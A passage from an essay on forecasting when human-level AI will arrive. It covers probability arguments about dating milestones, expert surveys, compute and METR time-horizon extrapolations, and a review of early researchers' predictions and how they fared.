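which makes E equal to 20. After thirty failures E is still 20, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Immediately before the roll that succeeds, the correct answer to "how many more, on average?" is 20.

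The wait also varies widely around that average. The chance of seeing no 1 in n rolls is (19/20)ⁿ, which first drops below a half at roll 14, so the median wait is 14 rolls. The 10th percentile is roll 3 and the 90th is roll 45. If a milestone really had a 5% chance of arriving each year, a person who said "about twenty years" in 1976 and again in 1996 would have been right both times. Benzon's remark that twenty years is "a standard number" for predictions like his therefore need not be a criticism.

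Even so, the die example doesn't justify refusing to forecast. Someone who knows the odds can say that a 1 has a 64% chance of appearing within 20 rolls, and that forecast will be well calibrated over many games. But nobody knows the odds for AI milestones. Forecasters use the term "hazard rate" for the chance that a milestone not yet reached will be reached in the next year, and for a program like Prospero that rate could plausibly have been high, low or close to zero.

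Suppose the rate for some milestone never changes, and a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 20%, 5% or 1% a year.

| Yearly chance | Belief at the start | Chance of no arrival in 20 years | Belief after 20 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| 1% | 33% | 82% | 69% |

Averaging the third column gives a 40% chance that the milestone is still missing after 20 years, so the chance of arrival by then is about 60%. If the 20 years pass without it, the forecaster should conclude that the rate is probably low. The last column shows these updated beliefs, calculated by dividing each entry in the third column by the column's total. The chance of arrival in the next 20 years is now only about 33%, and the expected wait has grown from 42 years to 75. The expected wait couldn't grow in the die example, because the roller knew the odds from the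 beginning.

Something like this may explain why Benzon changed his mind about Prospero between 1976 and 2014. It also makes McCarthy's range look less silly. If the three rates are equally likely, the interval from the 10th percentile to the 90th runs from year 2 to year 121.

People who refuse to give a date can reasonably object to the column of starting beliefs. If the forecaster had instead put 80% on the lowest rate and 10% on each of the others, the chance of arrival within 20 years would have been 31% instead of 60%. The forecaster mostly has to make up the starting beliefs for a capability nobody has ever built, because there are no records to settle them as there are for dice or rainfall. The arithmetic that follows can then make these numbers seem more reliable than they are. The real rate is also unlikely to stay constant, since it depends on money and methods, both of which changed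 drastically for machine translation after 1966.

### What happens to people who answer

Some refusals have less to do with probability than with the consequences of being wrong in public. Naming a date often benefits some people and harms others. Hutchins thinks the 1954 demonstration made sponsors more generous and less questioning than they should have been, so the optimism brought in money for a while. Other researchers disliked learning about the demonstration from the newspapers and thought it premature. By his account, it also damaged the credibility of later demonstrations, and researchers today are "less willing to indulge in speculations for journalists".

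AI as a whole had a similar experience. Muehlhauser concludes that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to guard against optimistic predictions. He quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who says that when the field revived in the 1980s, some older researchers warned their younger colleagues about overclaiming. McCarthy may be an example of this shift. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

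More recent researchers have mostly hedged when reporters asked them for dates. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* collects answers from a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague. Irakli Beridze, who led a United Nations center on AI, said that no one could name a time frame with any authority and that human-level AI might never arrive. Kenneth Stanley of Uber's AI laboratory offered "between 20 and 2,000 years". Marek Rosa, who ran an AI company, said he had no idea, then said ten years because the organizers wanted a year. Ben Goertzel jokingly chose December 8, 2026, his 60th birthday. Yet in a poll at the same conference, 37% said within ten years and only 2% said never. People may be bolder when they answer anonymously, though the poll probably reached many people who never spoke on stage.

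Vagueness doesn't reliably protect a forecaster from ridicule either. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson describes being ridiculed on Twitter in 2023 for a podcast he had recorded with Yudkowsky in 2009. He had declined to say when superhuman AI would arrive, explaining that his uncertainty was "in the exponent" and that for all he knew it could take thousands of years. By 2023 his answer looked like a bad prediction, though he had meant it as a refusal to predict.

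He has since given a number for a related question, the probability that a superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, and he satirized the practice when he explained how he chose it. His friends who worry most about AI would consider about 50% sane, and his other friends about 0.1%. He took the geometric mean, roughly 2%, so that "both camps would sneer at me equally". People who give numbers under social pressure may often choose them in a similar way, even if few forecasters say so.

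A researcher with a selfish reason to keep quiet can still be right that the date is unknowable, and one who names a date because it attracts funding may be right about it too. The incentives don't make refusal correct, but they do suggest that the dates in circulation are a poor sample of what experts think, since the people most worried about being wrong don't give one.

Other people refuse to give a date because they reject the question. In an April 2025 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, the hosts discussed a forecast that superintelligence could be two years away. Bender said that artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI, is neither inevitable "nor possibly even real". On this view, asking when it will arrive assumes that it is a definite thing and that it is coming, which suits the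 companies raising money to build it. The objection about definitions has some force, since survey respondents gave dates decades apart for two nearly identical descriptions of human-level AI. It is much weaker against a forecast about a specific test with fixed rules. Someone who thinks a milestone may never arrive can still forecast it by giving it a low probability.

### Whether refusing is a forecast in disguise

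The usual complaint about refusal is that people who won't name a date still have to act on some guess about it, and no one can check that guess. Aaronson came to accept that the first part of this complaint applied to him. He had believed that "thousands of years, for all I know" expressed extreme uncertainty, because he knew of no trend that anyone could reliably extend to human-level AI. He still thinks there was no such trend, but he now thinks he was wrong to demand proof only from people who expected a dramatic change and never from people who expected none. In practice, he had treated his ignorance as a forecast that things would stay much as they were.

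Many others had thought the same. Misha Belkin, a machine-learning theorist, replied to Aaronson that in 2010 the theory of learning had seemed to rule out such progress by any method in the foreseeable future. He had thought new methods could take 100 or even 1,000 years.

ALPAC's message changed in a similar way as it reached readers. Its members had written that no one could rule out a sudden success. Hutchins says that the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and for years funders behaved as if ALPAC had said it would never work.

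A refusal can avoid this if the person's plans make sense whether the milestone comes early or late. That was true of Hays and Benzon's work toward Prospero, and Yudkowsky wanted safety work to begin at once for a comparable reason. In the hazard-rate illustration, one set of starting beliefs gave a 60% chance of arrival within 20 years and the other gave 31%. Someone might fairly decline to choose between those figures, but both are far too high to justify planning as though the milestone won't arrive. A person who plans that way has made a forecast, even if they refuse to give a date.

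The complaint about scoring is harder to answer. A refusal gets no Brier score, so readers can't tell a wise refuser from a lazy one. Aaronson is still tempted to stop predicting altogether and "stay consistent in my refusal", because people keep talking him into forecasts that he later regrets. That would be honest, but others could learn nothing from it. In a reply to him, Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called some of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and the reasoning behind them weak. But he said many had proved accurate, certainly more so than Norvig's own, and that he had gradually come to lean toward Kurzweil. That shift was possible only because Kurzweil had published his dates.

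In 1976, Hays gave years for the steps he understood, which other people could check, and gave none for Prospero. That may be the best compromise found by any researcher who refuses to date hard capabilities. The case for refusing to date something like Prospero also depends on the claim that people who do date such things can't do it well, and their forecasts can show whether that is true.

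## The case for giving a date

People who make decisions about AI usually can't wait until the experts are sure. A government has to set this year's budget for testing AI systems, and a foundation has to choose between a two-year research program and a ten-year one. If experienced researchers won't give them a date, they will use someone else's or act on a guess they haven't examined.

A rough probability is often enough to make a decision. Suppose safety research costing $10 million would prevent $100 million of harm if human-level AI arrived within 20 years, and would achieve nothing otherwise. A foundation that cares only about expected savings should pay for it if the chance of arrival is above 10%. In the hazard-rate illustration, two sets of starting beliefs gave chances of 60% and 31%. Both are above 10%, so the foundation can fund the research without deciding which set is right.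 If the research cost $50 million, the threshold would be 50% and the foundation would have to decide. A very unsure forecaster can still help with the $10 million decision, but only by stating a probability.

Defense planners argue about how likely a particular crisis is, but they prepare for it anyway if it is plausible and serious enough. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat forecasts of human-level AI the same way, and to decide in advance which events would make them rethink their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. Hays might have been comfortable with much of this, since it doesn't require a single date. But someone still has to judge what is plausible by 2030, and that judgment is a dated forecast even without a number.

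### Finding out sooner

A stated probability also lets forecasters discover a mistake in time to correct it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. Cotra's median for December was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

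The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and December was still nine months away. But Cotra had given numbers that could be compared with the estimate, and within two months she had a reason to revise them.

### Single breakthroughs and long-run totals

Correcting a forecast is of little use if the subject has no regularity to learn from. Grace and colleagues accepted in 2017 that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, and they cited a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations did. They were still optimistic about forecasting because long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been "impressively regular". AI programs had also improved fairly steadily at playing games, computer vision and solving a standard kind of logic puzzle.

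The 20-sided die shows how both claims can be true. Someone waiting for the next 1 can't say when it will come, but she should expect about 100 of them in 2,000 rolls, and 95% of the time the total will be between 81 and 119. If progress is the sum of many small advances, a forecaster can predict the total without predicting any one of them.

This helps only with milestones that depend on the total. McCarthy thought human-level AI needed a couple of particular ideas, and waiting for those is more like waiting for the next 1. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of milestone she faces, and the three main forecasting methods handle that decision differently.

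### Pooling expert judgment

The simplest way to choose a date is to rely on experts' estimates. For the 2017 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

Averaging has a mathematical advantage under the Brier score. For any group of forecasts p and an outcome o,

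(average p − o)² = average of (p − o)² − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Suppose three people say 10%, 40% and 70%, and the event doesn't happen. They score 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. Their pooled forecast of 40% scores 0.16, and the difference of 0.06 is exactly the spread. The pooled forecast can never do worse than the average member, though it can easily do worse than the best one.

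Pooling forecasts doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and machine-learning researchers read the same papers and use the same tools. Pooling can also hide disagreements that deserve attention. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference. Knowledge of machine learning seems unlikely to explain that pattern.

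The figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The milestone is a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every "primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors and judged by 2025 performance. The system has to do this on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor. To make the question checkable, the institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. (A footnote describes a different standard, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical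 work tasks, so some looseness remains.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. The dates assume that it does, so the overall chances are lower:

| Year | Experts' chance of arrival by then, if it comes before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The last column multiplies each chance by 80%, which is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. It suggests that the experts' even-odds date is in the late 2050s, though most people will quote 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

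The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 describe uncertainty within the experts' forecast, not how far apart individual panelists were. Two groups with the same median can also have very different levels of internal disagreement. On the narrower question of when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

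None of these people gave a date for reading a play, but their answers bear on it. Teaching and writing about literature is a mostly non-physical occupation, so a system that met the definition would outperform nearly all English professors at most of their work. Unless reading plays fell within the exempt 10% of tasks, a 40% chance of that system by 2050 implies at least a 40% chance of a program that reads plays as well as a professor. The chance could be much higher, since a program might read plays that well decades before one could do the other tasks. This reasoning doesn't apply to the later Prospero, which had to work like a human mind.

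### Extrapolating computing power

Before she joined METR, Cotra tried to base a date on something easier to measure than opinion. In her 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated when somebody would be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution's.

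The calculation began with how many arithmetic operations the training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took reference points from biology. A human brain does the equivalent of very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in somewhat under 10⁹ seconds, which suggests about 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning. At the high end, she estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors had done about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She put most of the weight between these two figures, on estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

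To estimate how quickly people would close the gap, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years up to a ceiling. Combining these assumptions with the earlier inputs gave a median date of about 2050.

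The rates combine by addition. Two and a half years per halving is 0.4 doublings of effective computing a year, so the three inputs together give about 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5, or 1.3 doublings a year. If the largest affordable training run were 100 million times too small, the gap would be 26.6 doublings and would take about 20 years to close. The result depends heavily on the input for algorithms:

| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | Doublings a year, all inputs | Years to close the gap |
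|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 1.3 | 20 |
| 16 months | 1.65 | 16 |
| 8 months | 2.4 | 11 |

This simplified version ignores the ceiling on spending, but it shows what later reviewers blamed. When Cotra wrote, the only attempt to measure algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found a halving time of 16 months in image recognition. She thought progress on harder problems would be slower, so she rounded the halving time up. Later estimates for language models are closer to eight months. A reviewer who checked her inputs in 2026 found most of the other inputs more or less correct, and concluded that her date would still have been much too late if she had rounded down.

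Other critics doubt that a single bad number was the problem. When Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, she listed around five changes to the model, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. She attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversation rather than to events. A model with that many adjustable parts could easily end up giving whatever date its author's colleagues find respectable. The reply is that she had little freedom with the input that mattered most, because only one study existed. Nobody can settle a question about unconscious motives, but reviewers could at least check the inputs against real-world evidence, while the median date itself is still more than twenty years away.

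This method has an obvious weakness for dating a program that reads plays, because computing power is not a capability and nothing in Cotra's model concerns language. Sarma and colleagues answer that computing trends still help predict progress, because the trends follow from the economics of hardware and because AI performance has improved regularly with scale. They are right about broad progress, but regular improvement in predicting text doesn't establish when a model will understand why Hero faints.

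The method is better at ruling dates out. The fastest computer at the end of 1996 did about 10¹² operations a second, so it would have taken around 30,000 years to do the 10²⁴ operations in Cotra's lowest estimate. If Prospero had to learn as a person does, a forecaster who could foresee the growth of hardware might have rejected Benzon's date in advance. But Benzon had in mind a hand-written Prospero, which might have needed far less computing.

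### Extrapolating measured performance

METR's measure tracks what models can do, so using it doesn't require guessing how computing turns into ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the AI should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The AI usually takes much less time.

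To calculate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use estimates. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly a half, so h is the 50% horizon. The average hides a lot of variation. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

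Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in this update the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

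Take a work week as 40 hours and a work year as 2,000. Going from one to the other is a factor of 50, or log₂ 50 = 5.64 doublings. Starting on November 20, 2026, the date of a one-year horizon is then:

| Doubling time | Basis | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | Models since 2019 | December 2029 |
| 130.8 days | Models since 2023 | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | July 2028 |
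| 88.6 days | Models since 2024 | April 2028 |

All four dates depend on the doubling time staying fixed. METR (2026) sees a good argument that it won't, because human-level AI would have an infinite horizon and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. If doubling takes 3.6 months now and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 3.6/0.1, or 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. If each takes 20% less, the total is 18 months and the date is May 2028, before the trend with a fixed 3.6-month doubling time reaches a work year. METR has little data on how fast doubling times will shrink, so a forecaster who builds this into a model has to assume a rate, and that assumption mostly determines the date.

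Errors in the current horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors in those times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the July 2028 date by only about four months. METR's most skilled human testers may have done the hardest tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well, but this has not been tested.

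A more serious problem is that making a task ten times longer doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour in 2025, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may come from models crossing this easier range.

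The tasks may also be unlike real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) infers horizons for recent models from their benchmark scores. At 80% success, these are 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. That gap is a little over five doublings. If real work improved at the benchmark rate, it would trail by about a year and a half, which is tolerable for a long forecast. But Naam also finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, though a few months is a short period on which to base that conclusion. ErnestScribbler's check doesn't address whether the tasks resemble real work, since it tests METR's arithmetic on the same tasks.

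By 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of more than three and a half hours, but that doesn't show it could read *Much Ado About Nothing*, even though the play takes only about two and a half hours to perform. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike a reading of a play. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is probably closer to reading Shakespeare than fixing software is. The models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

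The best reply is to measure the capability itself. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with horizons of very different lengths. Scholars could blind-grade each new model's answers about unfamiliar plays. After a few years, a forecaster would have a trend in something close to the milestone, but would still have to say what score counts as reading.

### 2027 or 2050

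The methods can disagree widely even about the same measure. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours required 2.4 more doublings, which would take until August 2027 even at METR's slowest doubling time. The median expert forecast was 2030, so the experts either expected a sharp slowdown or gave the trend little weight. In May, before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

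METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Because they had published that number, they had to admit that their model was wrong and look for the reason.

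The forecasters now expect AI to surpass a company's whole human research staff in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Their supporting extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but several depend on recent evidence from one company, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, whereas the institute's experts gave roughly a 20% chance of a similar milestone by 2039.

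What happens by the end of 2027 will help to decide between the two forecasts, though an arrival may be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose the experts' forecast implies a 3% chance of arrival before 2028, and Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies 50%. An arrival would then favor Lifland and colleagues by about seventeen to one, while its absence would favor the experts by only about two to one.

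## What became of the dates given for human-level AI

Nobody can score the 2027 and 2050 forecasts yet, but researchers have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed, and all the ones that have passed were too early. Learning more from the record requires knowing who gave the dates, exactly what they forecast and whether their colleagues agreed.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

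Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known early forecasts in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The speech was joint work with Allen Newell and was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. In the same period, computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also expected psychologists to express most of their theories as computer programs, or at least in terms of them.

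The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), reproduces Simon's reasoning behind the list. He pointed to a handful of working programs, including one that proved theorems, one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors and one that composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned that there were still very few successful programs like these. But some of them used heuristics, rules of thumb that often find a good answer without checking every possibility, and he believed that people solved vague everyday problems the same way. If he was right, researchers already had the main idea and mostly needed to extend it.

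The chess forecast is the easiest of the four to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the speech. Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. The music forecast is much harder to score, because he didn't say which critics had to approve or how many. None of the four was a forecast of human-level AI. Simon gave no date for that, saying only that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in "a visible future".

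In an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. A memoir by Hans Berliner, reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, may explain why. Berliner, who knew a great deal about chess, had laughed at the chess forecast because the program behind it had never played a tournament game. When he brought this up in later years, Simon always answered that such predictions mattered because they galvanized the field. The chess forecast may have done that, but it was still thirty years out. If Simon chose his dates partly to inspire people, they are weak evidence of what he thought likely.

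Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it under 1965, which would make the deadline 1985, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service or some kinds of problem solving.

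This defense is only partly convincing, because Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage. If a machine does bookkeeping a hundred times as fast as a person but operates an excavator only twice as fast, and machines are scarce, it makes economic sense to use the machines for bookkeeping and have people dig. People could therefore keep many jobs even if machines were capable of doing all of them. Simon's sentence describes such a world, and read that way, his forecast failed in 1980.

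### Good's moving date

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good was more explicit. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

By 1962 Good had a rough plan. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, the same engineers could probably match a human baby, and with slightly more, the baby Newton. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

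He then began to change the date. In 1965 he wrote that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would probably exist by the end of the century. In 1970 he predicted such a machine for 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Good's forecasts were better constructed than Simon's. He gave ranges, stated his main assumption and said how likely he thought it was. He also learned from the years without success, estimating that the machine was 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970. The expected wait in the hazard-rate illustration grows in the same way when nothing arrives. But his ranges were far too narrow, and even the last of them ended in 2004 without the machine arriving.

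### The machine that would read Shakespeare by 1978

In 1970, six years before Hays declined to give a date for Prospero, *Life* magazine published Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". The machine would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", and within months of that it would teach itself to the level of a genius.

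Minsky denied saying this. He wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, according to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that his group had never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computer systems at the time. Yet Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a ramp into place, roll up the ramp and knock a block off a platform.

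Darrach made other errors that are easy to check. He spelled the robot's name, Shakey, without the "e" throughout, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot, with suitable equipment and instructions, could travel around the moon for months without a signal from earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Darrach's reporting on language gives another reason for doubt. He wrote that computers were still "in nursery school" with ordinary language and that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to make one understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain to a computer that Mary, who had a little lamb, hadn't eaten it. Someone working on that problem would have had good reason to think a machine that could read Shakespeare was more than eight years away.

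None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted. The denials come from people whose reputations the article had damaged, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. But Minsky rejected the quotation at once, and the reporter was careless, so it shouldn't count as his forecast.

The same caution applies to Darrach's account of the colleagues he says he consulted. He reports that many thought the date was wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common reply, which would mean 1985. He named none of them, so nobody could deny having said it.

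Even Minsky's undisputed statements were optimistic. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but he said only that they "may", so the statement can't be proved false. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That forecast had failed by about 2000 on any ordinary meaning of "generation".

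### What other computer scientists expected

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level:

| Expected wait | Share of answers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Wrong since 1992 at the latest |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Wrong since 2022 at the latest |
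| More than 50 years | 42% | Still open |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, puts the median answer at 50 years. Respondents apparently couldn't choose anything between 20 and 50 years, so the median could have been lower with more options. Even so, the typical respondent in 1972 was far more cautious than Good or Minsky, and no more optimistic than researchers in most surveys since 2005.

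Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident people were, so nobody can score them individually. Shares of votes aren't really probabilities, but one can treat them as a pooled forecast that gives human-level AI a 27% chance by 1992 and a 59% chance by 2022. The Brier scores are 0.07 and 0.35. The first is quite good, and anyone certain of either date would have scored 1. A funder who had used the shares as probabilities in 1972 would have done much better than one who believed the famous forecasts.

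Some prominent people had been cautious even earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

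Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come. He suggests that skeptics may have had less reason to write about it than optimists did. If so, the published dates come mostly from optimists.

Muehlhauser also tried to work out whether he would have believed the optimists. He thinks he might have if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. But he read Dreyfus already knowing what happened next, and he admits he can't be sure how persuasive the critique would have seemed at the time.

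### Samuel marks his own predictions

Very few of the AI pioneers went back and reviewed their predictions. Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM that improved with experience, was an exception. A few years after the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, he published two papers with predictions for 1984, and in 1981 he reviewed how those predictions were holding up.

| Prediction for 1984 | Samuel's verdict in 1981 |
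|---|---|
| Computers about 1,000 times as fast, and much smaller and cheaper | Largely right |
| Computers take over business paperwork | Right |
| Personal computers connect to large central data banks | Well on the way, but not yet portable |
| Every computer's operating system can learn | Wrong |
| People say what they want done and the computer works out how | Unlikely by 1984 |
| Automatic translation of telephone calls | Too optimistic |
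| Libraries of books survive only as museums in advanced countries | Completely wrong |

He had also expected computers to beat the world champions at checkers, chess and go, and to write millions of detective stories, and his only comment on these expectations was "Well, well."

Samuel's forecasts were most accurate where engineers had to make existing machines faster, smaller and cheaper, and least accurate where somebody first had to discover how a machine could learn or understand language. His failed forecast about libraries fits this pattern less well. He attributed such failures partly to terminals and data transmission, which had improved more slowly than computers.

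He said he had deliberately tried to think in terms of exponential growth and feared he had overdone it. Like Simon, he had also written his forecasts partly for their effect. He wanted to make people notice the computer, and he reminded his audience that he was working for IBM at the time.

He still graded himself generously overall. He blamed the failure of speech recognition on interrupted funding and the lack of machine translation on the low pay of human translators. He concluded that his predictions had not been too far out of line, given what people knew in the 1950s. Someone else might have been harsher, since nearly everything on the list that required intelligence had failed. He also guessed that he would have made much the same predictions for 2000, and that many of them might come true by then. A date of 2000 would have been right for chess but too early for go.

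### Ninety-five predictions

Individual stories can't show whether researchers in general are bad at dating human-level AI. The best-known attempt to find out began when the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

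The forecasts had to be reduced to single years before they could be compared, and Armstrong describes how he did this in *AI timeline prediction data*. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50% chance when there was one, and the median for a group of experts. He did not adjust the date when a forecast was for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI. He included his own prediction, made in 2007, that human-level AI would arrive in 2207, though he no longer believed it.

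Under these rules, 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Benzon's estimate of twenty years for Prospero falls within the same range. A popular explanation is that predicting a date about twenty years away makes forecasters' work sound important without risking embarrassment before they retire.

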